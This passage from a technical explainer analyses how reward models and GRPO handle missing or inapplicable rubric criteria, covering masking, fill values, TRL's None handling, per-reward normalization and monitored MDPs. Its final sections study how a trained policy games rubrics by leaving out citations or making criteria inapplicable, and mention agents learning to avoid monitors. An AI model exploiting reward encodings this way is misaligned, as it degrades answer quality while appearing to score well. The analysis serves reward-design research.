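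NVIDIA's tutorial *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method* combines the Open Assistant and HelpSteer files and trains one model on all nine attributes. NVIDIA's training code uses −100 to mark labels for masking. This is a safer placeholder than 0, which is also a valid rating on the 0 to 4 scale. If a bug let the placeholder into the loss, a 0 would look like an ordinary low rating, while a −100 would produce an error large enough to notice (10,609 when squared, for a prediction of 3).

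Masking still leaves a bias if the rated examples differ from the unrated ones in ways the model's inputs don't capture (the "missing not at random" problem). Suppose annotators skip citations they can't trace, and many of those are invented. The 60% of answers with ratings average 0.9, and the other 40% would have averaged 0.4, so the true average is 0.70. The masked model learns 0.9. With a midpoint fill it would have learned 0.74, which is closer, but only because 0.5 happens to be near the missing average. A better remedy is to rate some of the skipped cases and add those ratings to the training data.

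If labels are missing because the answers have no citations, the masked model's prediction of 0.9 is correct for answers with citations, but no prediction is correct for the rest, because the attribute doesn't apply to them.

### How much each rating counts

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) applied a masked loss to ArmoRM's merged data, which they count as 569,000 examples. Their model, DRM, predicts a range of plausible ratings instead of a single one, because people often disagree about the same response. The researchers train it by adding random noise to the real ratings and having it predict that noise. To score a new response, DRM starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, repeating this 32 times to get 32 sets of ratings.

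The loss has the form above, with noise in place of ratings:

$$L = \frac{\sum_k o_k (\hat{\epsilon}_k - \epsilon_k)^2}{\sum_k o_k}$$

Here *ε<sub>k</sub>* is the noise added to attribute *k* and *ε̂<sub>k</sub>* is the model's prediction of it. Dividing by the number of rated attributes gives every example the same total weight, however many ratings it has. A rating that stands alone therefore counts five times as much as one of five. The effect is large with the dataset sizes listed for ArmoRM:

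| Dataset | Examples | Ratings per example | Weight of each rating | Total weight per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 48,000 |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 7,000 |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |

BeaverTails has fewer examples than HelpSteer, but its single attribute, safety, gets more than four times the weight of HelpSteer's correctness attribute. This difference is an unintended result of how many questions each dataset's annotators answered.

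Dividing the summed loss by the total number of ratings in the training batch would make every rating count equally, so attributes with more ratings would have more influence on training. Averaging within each attribute first would make every attribute count equally, but a rare attribute would then depend on a few heavily weighted ratings. The choice matters most when the attributes share trainable layers, as DRM's do. If ratings are missing because some criteria are "not applicable", dividing each response's loss by its number of ratings gives more weight to each rating, and to any error in it, when few criteria apply.

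DRM averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, better than ArmoRM's 62.3. Both models were trained with missing ratings left out of the loss, so the difference isn't evidence about masking.

### Weighting attributes by prompt

ArmoRM combines 19 predictions into one reward. Their weights need to vary with the prompt, since safety matters a lot for a dangerous request and much less for a math problem. Wang and colleagues therefore added a gating layer, a small network that computes 19 weights from the prompt. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The researchers trained this layer on pairs of responses to give the preferred response the higher total, and kept the rest of the model fixed.

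A gate like this can approximate prompt-level applicability. If it gives code readability almost no weight on a medical question, the other attributes receive that weight, much as they do under masking with rescaling. But the gate isn't trained on labels for whether an attribute applies. A low weight may mean that the attribute doesn't apply, rarely affects people's preferences, or is predicted unreliably. And since the gate's only input is the prompt, it gives citation accuracy the same weight whether or not a response contains citations.

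ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. It reused the language model from a conventional reward model of the same size, which scored 83.6. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the gate and how much came from the attribute ratings.

The model also relies heavily on predictions for unrated examples. To counter a bias toward long responses, the researchers subtracted a multiple of predicted verbosity from each attribute's score. The verbosity ratings came only from HelpSteer, about 6% of the data, and the researchers set the size of the correction using UltraFeedback, which has no verbosity ratings. Relying on predictions is reasonable for verbosity, because every response has a length and the model can learn to recognize long responses in any dataset. It would make little sense for citation accuracy,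 because not every response has citations.

### What an untrained output returns

A reward model outputs a number for every attribute on every response, including attributes masked during training. If an attribute had no ratings anywhere, its number is arbitrary. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was trained on HelpSteer2's five attributes but kept the earlier model's nine-number format. NVIDIA warns that the first four numbers "are not trained or used" and recommends giving them zero weight when combining the nine. Averaging all nine would add meaningless values to the reward.

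The problem is harder to notice when an attribute is rated for some kinds of response but not others. A model that learned citation accuracy only from answers with citations will still output a number for an answer without any. It may output 0.9 because the answer is formal and well organized, like the accurately cited answers in its training data. Another uncited answer to the same question, equally correct but more casual, might get 0.6. Neither number measures citation accuracy, yet the first answer gets a higher reward. If the two are otherwise tied, GRPO turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

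DRM routinely extrapolates like this because of how it handles masks. During training, the network receives the mask as an input, with zeros as placeholders for missing ratings. When it scores a new response, the mask marks all 19 attributes as active, a combination that never occurred in its training data. The reward is the unweighted average of the 19 predictions. Five of the attributes are about code, so about a quarter of the reward for an answer about paracetamol comes from predictions about code. DRM's good benchmark results suggest that this often does little harm, perhaps because the predictions mostly track general quality. A developer who needs each prediction to measure its named attribute can't rely on those results.

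Adding weak attribute predictions to a reward can also make it worse. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on preferences between responses and another on attribute ratings. When they combined the two to choose the best of many responses to prompts from a different source than the training data, the chosen responses were worse than those chosen with the preference model alone.

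Training the preference and attribute parts on a shared network fixed this. The preference data and attribute ratings don't need to cover the same responses, so plentiful preference data can improve attribute predictions where ratings are scarce. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum for the average of the attribute predictions. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single attribute, so the citation prediction could still be meaningless for an uncited answer.

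### Penalizing reactions to irrelevant details

A masked loss doesn't teach the model what to do when an attribute is irrelevant. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward model to ignore irrelevant details, using masks that cover inputs rather than missing labels. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the positions and the arm's rotation. People demonstrate what they want and add an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A demonstration alone is ambiguous, because a path that avoids the laptop may also pass close to the person.

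A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers matter. During training, the researchers add random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalize any change in the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{j} (1-a_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if number *j* matters, *s* is the original situation, and *s*<sup>(*j*)</sup> is the same situation with noise added to number *j*. The full objective is the usual loss for learning from the demonstrations plus a multiple of this penalty summed over them.

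The researchers compared this with replacing irrelevant numbers with zero and with giving the model the instruction without a mask. In simulation, they varied five features of the robot's path, such as its distance from the laptop. Each could be desirable, undesirable or irrelevant, which makes 242 possible preferences. They trained on 40 of these, then fine-tuned and tested on 30 others.

With perfect masks, both masking methods beat the unmasked model, which needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the penalty method. With masks from the language model, replacing numbers with zero worked poorly, but the penalty still helped. The researchers think this is because replacing numbers with zero permanently deletes useful information when the mask is wrong, while under the penalty the model can still learn from the demonstrations that a detail matters.

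For six simple preferences with clear instructions, the masks included every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers they included were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", almost half were irrelevant. When a language model first worked out the intended meaning from the demonstration, this fell to about 30%, but the masks missed slightly more of the relevant numbers.

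Hwang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. They compared the path chosen using each reward model with the best available path and measured how much worse it was. Relative to the unmasked model, the penalty reduced this shortfall by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with the language model's masks.

This study didn't involve scoring text, and adapting the idea to rubrics would take some work. A developer can't add noise to an answer's tone as they could to a coordinate, but they could have a model rewrite an uncited answer in several styles and penalize changes in the citation score. The mask would also have to depend on the response, or the penalty could teach the reward model to ignore an invented study when an answer cites one.

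### Predicting applicability

A steadier citation score is still a score, and an uncited answer shouldn't have one. The reward model needs a second output for each attribute that estimates whether the attribute applies. ArmoRM's gate is the closest thing to this in the models above, but it can't tell two responses to the same prompt apart. To train such an output, the developer has to keep four kinds of label separate:

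| Stored label | Loss for the attribute's score | Loss for applicability |
|---|---|---|
| A rating | Included | Target is 1 |
| Not applicable | Masked | Target is 0 |
| Cannot assess | Masked | Target is 1 |
| Nobody labeled it | Masked | Masked |

The score for attribute *k* is still *f<sub>k</sub>*, and the new output *â<sub>k</sub>* is the estimated probability that the attribute applies. The reward becomes

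$$r = \frac{\sum_k \hat{a}_k w_k f_k}{\sum_k \hat{a}_k w_k}$$

This is masking with rescaling, with a predicted probability in place of the judge's yes or no. If *â<sub>k</sub>* is close to 0, the untrained score has little effect. Rescaling still adds noise and bias, and errors in the applicability estimate add more. A developer who prefers a fixed fill for some attributes can use *â<sub>k</sub>* to decide when to apply it.

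Merged datasets can't supply the applicability labels by themselves. If the label were 1 where a rating exists and 0 where it doesn't, the model would learn to recognize which dataset an example came from. HelpSteer's summaries, for example, would be labeled as having no humor to rate only because the dataset didn't collect humor ratings. For some attributes, a short program can produce the labels by checking whether a response contains code or a reference. For the others, annotators or a judge have to label a sample from every dataset for whether the attribute applies, including the datasets that never rated it.

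## Turning criterion scores into policy updates

Before GRPO updates the policy, it takes the rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts their mean from each one. An encoding of "not applicable" therefore affects training only if it changes the differences between those rewards, or the scale of those differences. This depends mainly on whether a criterion's applicability is determined by the prompt or by each response.

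### When the fill cancels

If a criterion does not apply to a prompt, every response to that prompt gets the same fill. As before, the reward of response *i* is (1 − *p*)*s<sub>i</sub>* + *pv*, where *p* is the share of the weight on inapplicable criteria, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the average on the other criteria and *v* is the fill. Both *p* and *v* are the same for the whole group, so subtracting the group's mean gives

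$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = (1-p)\big(s_i - \text{mean}(s)\big)$$

The fill value no longer appears. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the factor 1 − *p*, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Suppose one of five equally weighted criteria does not apply, and four responses average 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 on the other four criteria.

| Treatment | Rewards | Differences from the mean | Advantages |
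|---|---|---|---|
| Fail mark | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 | +1.16, +0.39, −0.39, −1.16 |
| Midpoint | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 | +1.16, +0.39, −0.39, −1.16 |
| Full mark | 1.00, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 | +1.16, +0.39, −0.39, −1.16 |
| Masking with rescaling | 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | +0.375, +0.125, −0.125, −0.375 | +1.16, +0.39, −0.39, −1.16 |

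A developer who uses standard GRPO and only has prompt-level criteria can therefore pick any fill. The choice changes the average reward on the training chart but not what the policy learns, because GRPO subtracts a separate mean for each prompt. An algorithm that subtracted one mean for the whole batch would discourage good responses to prompts with many fail marks, just because those prompts had lower rewards.

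The encoding matters more if the developer turns off division by the group's standard deviation. Hugging Face warns that update size then depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards and the mix of prompts in the batch. On the average prompt in Roy and colleagues' list, where 42% of the criteria do not apply, a fixed fill would make every advantage 58% as large as rescaling would. Prompts with few applicable criteria would then influence the policy less, which can help because scores based on few criteria are noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this effect, so a prompt with one applicable criterion gets advantages as large as those of a prompt with twenty.

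If training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, smaller advantages also give that penalty relatively more weight. Hugging Face's trainer leaves this penalty off by default.

Another setting subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. The trainer calculates that standard deviation from the raw rewards, so the fill has some effect even under prompt-level applicability. Suppose a batch has two prompts with four responses each. All five criteria apply to the first prompt, and its responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Only three apply to the second, and its responses meet one, one, two and two of them. Filling the other two criteria with the fail mark gives the second prompt rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the batch a standard deviation of 0.214. Filling them with the midpoint gives rewards of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and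 0.6, and a standard deviation of 0.185. Every advantage in the batch is 15% larger with the midpoint, including those for the first prompt. This acts like a slightly higher learning rate, which is rarely a problem but could mislead someone comparing the two encodings.

### What TRL does with a missing reward

The cancellation does not occur when applicability is decided separately for each response, because *p* then differs between responses in the same group. The result can depend on software details, as it does in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. Developers supply TRL with one or more reward functions, each of which returns a number for each response. A function can also return None, Python's marker for an absent value, if it does not apply to a response. According to Hugging Face, TRL then excludes that function from the calculation for that response.

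"Excludes" has two meanings in practice, because Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the 2026 code for the trainer, can combine reward functions in two ways:

- In "sum_then_normalize" mode, the trainer adds up the weighted outputs of all functions and then computes advantages from the totals. It skips None when adding, which is the same as adding 0.
- In "normalize_then_sum" mode, the trainer first normalizes each function's outputs within the group, using only the responses that got a number. It then adds up the normalized outputs, skipping None, and normalizes the totals over the whole batch. Skipping None thus gives the response the group's average for that function, as in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*.

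Neither mode passes the weight of a missing function to the others, so neither is masking with rescaling.

Suppose one function checks whether the answer is correct and another checks whether its citations are accurate. They have equal weights, and the citation function returns None for answers without citations. The table shows the total for each of four answers, with the advantage in brackets.

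| Answer | Summed first, marks of 1 and 0 | Summed first, marks of +1 and −1 | Normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accurate citation | 2 (+1.22) | 2 (+1.16) | 1.21 (+1.05) |
| Correct, invented citation | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.39) | −0.21 (−0.18) |
| Correct, no citations | 1 (0) | 1 (+0.39) | 0.50 (+0.43) |
| Wrong, no citations | 0 (−1.22) | −1 (−1.16) | −1.50 (−1.30) |

The last column assumes sample standard deviations throughout and a batch that contains only this group.

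If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, None counts as 0, the same as a failed citation check, so the correct answer without citations ties with the one that invented a study. When a fail scores −1 instead, None is midway between a pass and a fail, and the answer without citations ranks higher. The choice of marks therefore determines whether training encourages the answer without citations. It would make no difference if both functions applied to every answer, because switching from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 would only double the totals and shift them by a constant.

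A developer who sums first therefore chooses a fixed fill by choosing the marks, perhaps without realizing it. Hugging Face's examples use both sets of marks. To get a full-mark fill, the citation function could return 0 for accurate citations and −1 for invented ones. If correctness still earns 1 or 0, the four totals are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the correct answer without citations ties with the best one. To mask and rescale instead, the developer can calculate the rescaled average inside a single reward function, which gives 1.00, 0.50, 1.00 and 0.00.

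An advantage of normalizing first is that None counts as the group's average whether the marks are 1 and 0 or +1 and −1. But the citation function then compares answers that have citations only with each other. If just one answer in the group has citations, it is its own average, so the citation function adds nothing to its total even if every source is invented. If two answers have citations and all of them are invented, both answers get 0 from the function, the same as answers without citations. Marks of +1 and −1 in the other mode would penalize the invented citations in both cases. TRL doesn't require a minimum number of valid scores, as *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* does, but a minimum wouldn't restore the missing penalty.

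TRL records each reward function's average output over the responses that got a number, but not how many got None. Reward functions can log extra values, so a developer can easily add that count.

### When every function returns None

If every reward function returns None for a response, TRL logs a warning and assigns a total reward of 0. An example from Hugging Face would trigger this by accident. It trains a model on math and coding problems, with a reward function for each. The math function correctly returns None for coding problems, but the coding function does too, because it checks for the label "coding" while the dataset uses "code".

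All responses to a coding problem then get 0, so their mean is 0 and so is every advantage. Training would finish without an error, but the model would learn nothing from the reward functions on half of the example's prompts. The warning prints the details of one affected response. TRL also logs the share of responses in groups where every reward is the same, which would be suspiciously high if the trainer sums first. In the other mode, the trainer calculates this figure from the spread across the whole batch, so it usually wouldn't reveal the problem.

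A total of 0 is harmless when every response in the group has it, but not when only one does. Suppose three responses fail their only applicable check and get −1, while no check applies to a fourth. The mean is −0.75, and the fourth response has an advantage of +1.50, so training would strongly reinforce a response that no check had evaluated. If passes scored 1 and failures 0, the same response would tie with the failures. If TRL normalizes each reward function's scores before adding them, the unevaluated response gets an advantage of 0, which is the most sensible of the three results. TRL has a setting that removes cut-off answers from the update, but the trainer code has no equivalent for answers without a reward.

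None can also mean "cannot assess". According to a copy of the TRL documentation on Mintlify, the library's built-in accuracy function returns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and None if it cannot parse the reference solution. Whether the answer is correct still matters in that last case, but the function has nothing to check it against. All responses to a prompt share the same reference solution, so they all get None, and the value cancels when they are compared with each other.

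### The case for normalizing each reward separately

TRL's "normalize_then_sum" mode implements a method that Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed in *GDPO* (2026) for reasons unrelated to missing rewards. They argue that standard GRPO loses information when it adds up several rewards before normalizing. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail checks, each worth a reward of 1, and the first response passes neither. If the second passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, so the policy learns more from the larger difference.

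Liu and colleagues give another, less convincing example in which three responses each pass exactly one of two checks. The responses' totals tie, so they give GRPO no training signal. Liu and colleagues write that their own method would give these responses nonzero advantages. This is true of each reward alone, but a response that passes one check always fails the other, so the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and add up to 0 when weighted equally.

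Liu and colleagues tested the method by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, normalizing the rewards separately led to higher scores on both. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two cases above, but when they tried it, the format reward failed to converge. In a mathematics experiment with rewards for accuracy and short answers, standard GRPO's accuracy reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while their method's kept rising. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, their method's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for one model and 2.3% higher for another.

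These experiments used two or three rewards at a time, and the tool-calling rewards came from comparing the output with a known answer or a required format. Long rubrics scored by a model judge are a harder case, because normalizing can magnify the judge's errors. If 15 of 16 responses meet a criterion, the one that fails gets a normalized score of −3.75 and the others get +0.25 each. If eight meet it and eight fail, the scores are only about +0.97 and −0.97. A mistaken "not met" on a criterion that all the other responses meet would therefore count almost four times as much as a correct one on a criterion that half the responses fail.

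The method also gives more weight to prompts where more rewards apply. It adds up the normalized rewards, then divides all totals in the batch by the same number. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the spread of a prompt's totals grows with the square root of the number of rewards that apply, so a prompt with two applicable rewards gets advantages about 63% as large as those of a prompt with five. In standard GRPO, they would be equally large.

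### Criteria that count for more than their weight

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied a related problem with judges that give continuous scores. They took the judge's log-probability of answering "Yes" to a criterion and subtracted its log-probability of answering "No". They then wrote the score on criterion *k* as

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

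Here *Y<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and *a<sub>k</sub>* is the average score of responses that do not meet it. The reward gain, *Δ<sub>k</sub>*, is how much higher the judge scores responses that do meet it, on average, and *ε<sub>k</sub>* is noise. A judge that is confident about spelling but unsure about tone will have a larger gain for spelling, so spelling will influence the reward more even if the developer gave both criteria the same weight.

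The baseline *a<sub>k</sub>* cancels in a comparison of two responses, for the same reason that a constant fill does, but not if the criterion applies to only one of them. If a developer adds up raw scores and skips the missing ones, a response that meets the criterion gains *a<sub>k</sub>* + *Δ<sub>k</sub>*, apart from noise, over a response to which it does not apply. This difference can be negative if the judge tends to answer "No". Skipping a raw score is therefore equivalent to filling in the score for even odds between "Yes" and "No", which may be near the top or bottom of the criterion's range.

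#### Equalizing the gains

Rescaling each criterion so that all gains are equal can make rewards less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, and counted how often the rewards put a whole group of responses in the right order. With Mistral-7B as the judge, rescaling lowered the share from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Unequal gains do cause errors. On the first dataset, the judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the gains favored the better response, compared with 86.4% when they favored the worse one. But dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise on that criterion, and the added noise outweighed the benefit of equal gains.

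They instead recommend limiting extreme scores. Their method divides all of a group's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two values to the nearer one. No single criterion can then separate two responses by more than the distance between the medians. With Mistral-7B, this put 77.2% of groups in the right order on the first dataset and 16.1% on the second. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it raised the share from 84.9% with raw scores to 85.4% on the first dataset, and from 37.0% to 42.1% on the second. On a separate test set with equal weights, however, the stronger judge did slightly better with raw scores (81.6%) than with limited ones (81.0%).

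The researchers also used these rewards to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each and scored the results on a benchmark that runs from 10 to 100.

| Reward used in training | Writing score, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
| Raw scores | 45.8 |
| Judge's probability of "Yes" | 48.5 |
| Scores limited to the range between the medians | 52.2 |

The score was 6.4 points higher with limited scores than with raw ones, although the criteria, judge and weights were the same. How verdicts are converted into a reward can therefore matter a lot, at least for this older, fairly weak policy.

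Fan and colleagues did not test Liu and colleagues' method. Of their two normalizations, one divides by the spread of scores in a group, and the other by the average gap between responses that meet a criterion and those that do not. But they have a similar weakness. If all eight responses in a group cite their sources accurately, any spread in their citation scores is noise, and dividing by the spread makes this noise as large as a real difference on another criterion. Normalizing each criterion separately therefore seems better suited to a few reliable rewards than to a long rubric scored by an uncertain judge. Limiting extreme scores may be safer there, but its formula divides by the total weight of all criteria, so a developer would still have to decide what to do when some do not apply.

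### The neutral value depends on how rewards combine

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several goals with separate rewards, also combines rewards in ways other than adding or averaging. To leave a component out, the developer has to give it a value that doesn't change the result, and that value depends on how the rewards are combined. The table shows scores of 0.9 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, combined with an absent third component.

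| Rule | Value for the absent component | Result | Result if the absent component counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Product | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1, the top of the scale | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | None that always works, so rescale | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Treating None as 0, as TRL does, is correct for a sum in this sense, even though 0 also marked failure in the citation example. Replacing the sum with a product and keeping the 0 would do much more damage, because one inapplicable check would make the whole reward 0.

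An average has no fixed neutral value. A filled-in score leaves the average unchanged only if it equals the average of the other components, which differs from response to response. A geometric mean has the same problem. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.5 is the square root of 0.45, or 0.67. Filling in 1 for a third component would raise it to the cube root of 0.45, or 0.77.

A neutral value does not make responses comparable if different numbers of criteria apply to them. For example, two responses might both score 0.9 on every applicable criterion, even though two criteria apply to one response and five to the other.

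| Rule | Two criteria apply | Five criteria apply |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.80 | 4.50 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Average or geometric mean, rescaled | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing criterion scores favors responses to which many criteria apply, while multiplying them favors responses to which few apply. Taking the minimum also tends to favor responses with few applicable criteria, because each extra criterion is another chance for a low score. These biases don't affect the ranking within a group under prompt-level applicability, but under response-level applicability they can reward a policy for making more or fewer criteria apply.

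#### Rewards that depend on other rewards

Developers sometimes give one reward only if the response has earned another. Liu and colleagues recommend this when a policy optimizes for an easy goal, such as a short answer, at the expense of a harder one, such as a correct answer. They found that a policy may do so even if the developer gives the harder goal more weight. In their formula, the reward for the easy goal is 0 unless the reward for the harder goal reaches a threshold. Models trained this way did better on the harder goal than models trained with larger weights alone.

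If only correct answers should earn credit for being short, the developer should penalize wrong answers by returning a length reward of 0, not None. In TRL's "normalize_then_sum" mode, None would give a wrong answer average credit for length, while a correct but long answer would get less than average. The 0 also has to be the lowest possible length reward. If that reward ran from −1 to +1, a long, wrong answer would get 0 for length, while a long, correct one would get −1.

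The condition itself can also be inapplicable. If the user asks for a short poem, which has no correct answer, the poem should still be able to earn the reward for length. With pass-or-fail correctness, this scheme amounts to multiplying the two rewards, so an absent correctness check should count as 1. Software that stores the missing correctness score as "not a number", as TRL does, will normally treat the comparison with the threshold as false and withhold the reward, so the developer has to handle that case explicitly.

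### When the reward exists but the agent cannot see it

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied missing rewards most directly in tasks where an agent takes a series of actions. The standard model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the environment always produces a reward, but a separate "monitor" determines whether the agent sees it. When the agent can't see the reward, it receives the symbol ⊥ ("unobservable") instead. The agent's goal is still to maximize all its rewards, including the ones it can't see.

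Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, even though the floor is as wet as it would be with the owner home. They argue that the robot should not treat missing feedback as evidence that all behavior is equally good, nor learn to avoid its monitors. In a rubric, the missing feedback corresponds to "cannot assess", because the true value exists but was not observed.

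In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested what happens when an agent treats rewards it cannot see as zero. They simulated a robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering one that is already wet, but it cannot always see these rewards. They compared replacing unseen rewards with 0, learning only from actions whose rewards were visible, and training a neural network on the visible rewards to predict the rest.

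Counting unseen rewards as 0 or learning only from visible rewards could lead to worse policies than the robot might have learned, as Parisi and colleagues had already found in simpler environments. Where the robot can't see its rewards, watering a dry plant and flooding a wet one both count as 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. Learning only from visible rewards avoids these false zeros but teaches the robot nothing about cases where the reward is hidden. Predicting the missing rewards led to nearly optimal policies in some environments, including some where an agent that learned about each situation separately could never have known which policy was best.

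Prediction fails when the unseen cases differ from the seen ones in ways the network has not learned. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that the robot could then behave badly, acting on confident but wrong predictions. To address this, they train several reward models, sample *N* of them at each step, and update the policy using the average of the *k* that predict the worst results. This changes little where the models agree, but makes the agent more cautious where they disagree because none has seen a similar case.

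*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a more cautious agent, which assumes the worst about any reward it can never observe. In one example, the agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It will never find out what is on the left, so it assumes a snake and takes the gold. This guarantees the best worst-case outcome, but the agent sometimes misses the treasure.

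Assuming that unseen rewards are large can stop an agent from learning, so that it keeps repeating the same mistake. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small reward nearby at one end and a large one at the other. The agent sees these rewards only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. If it assumes every unseen reward is large, it will take the nearer one without pressing the button. It then sees nothing that could correct its assumption, so it makes the same choice every time.

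A developer can use similar approaches when the judge cannot open a citation. They can assume that the citation is false, as the FAIL setting in Rao and Callison-Burch's framework does for a penalty, or use a reward model to predict the verdict. They could also pay for access to the sources of a random sample of citations, which corresponds to the button.

The comparison is limited because these experiments used small simulated worlds, in which an agent learns from long series of actions, while GRPO compares complete answers to the same prompt. The model also doesn't cover "not applicable", since every action in it has a true reward.

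## How a policy learns to make criteria inapplicable

When a criterion's applicability depends on the response, a policy can raise its reward on that criterion either by meeting it more often or by writing answers to which it doesn't apply. Training reinforces whichever raises the reward, and leaving something out is usually easier to learn than doing it well. This incentive follows from the scoring formulas, but the experiments closest to testing it studied slightly different behaviors, such as refusing to answer or running past a length limit.

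### When it pays to escape a criterion

Take one criterion that carries a share *p* of the rubric's weight. Let *q* be the policy's expected score on it when it applies, and *s* its average on the other criteria. The expected reward is (1 − *p*)*s* + *pq*. If the policy makes the criterion inapplicable and nothing else changes, the encoding puts a value *v* in place of *q*, so the reward changes by

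$$p(v - q)$$

The policy gains by making a criterion inapplicable whenever *v* is greater than *q*. With a fixed fill, *v* is the fill value. Under rescaling, *v* is *s*, the policy's own average, so the policy gains by making inapplicable any criterion on which it would score below that average.

Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and a policy meets each of the first four 90% of the time. The fifth is that citations are accurate. One version of the policy meets it 30% of the time, and a better version meets it 95% of the time.

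| Treatment of an answer without citations | Reward without citations | Reward with citations, 30% accurate | Reward with citations, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail mark | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Midpoint | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Full mark | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Masking with rescaling | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Under the fail mark, both versions should always cite, even when nobody asked for sources. The weaker version then puts bad citations in 70% of its answers, because a bad citation scores no lower than no citation and a good one earns points. Under the other three encodings, the weaker version should stop citing. The full mark discourages even the better version from citing, because an answer with a citation can't score higher than one without.

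If the patient asked only for a dose, a policy improves by leaving out citations it would have got wrong. The omission is a problem if the patient needed sources and the judge marks the citation criterion "not applicable" anyway. It is also a problem if the policy replaces a named study with "research shows", because the answer still relies on evidence that nobody can check.

Rescaling also creates the opposite incentive, to make easy criteria apply. Making a criterion apply raises the reward if *q* is above *s*, so a policy that can always cite one famous textbook correctly gains by citing it everywhere.

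One fill gives a response without citations the average score of the responses to the same prompt that have them, as in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* and TRL's "normalize_then_sum" mode. This makes *v* equal *q* on average, which removes the average incentive to leave out citations within a prompt. The policy then gains only by leaving out citations that would have been worse than its usual ones for that prompt. But this fill also fails to penalize a policy whose citations are all bad.

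Escaping can also become permanent. If none of the 16 responses in a group cites anything, the citation criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. The policy then gets no feedback on citation quality and no signal to start citing again, even if "not applicable" is scored as a fail. An encoding that favors escape early in training, when the policy is still bad at citing, can therefore stop it from ever improving.

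### Giving a fixed reward for not answering

The closest direct test of a fixed fill comes from training models to decline questions they would get wrong. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed value *v* for declining. By the same reasoning as above, answering pays if the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{v - (-1)}{1 - (-1)} = \frac{v+1}{2}$$

With *v* at 0, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *TIAR* (2026) derives this threshold but objects that the threshold ignores how hard the questions are. It proposes setting *v* to 1 − 2*p̂*, where *p̂* is the share of attempts in the group that were correct. If 30% were correct, declining earns 0.4 and an attempt earns −0.4 on average. The break-even point is still 50%, so the change affects the strength of the incentive but not its direction.

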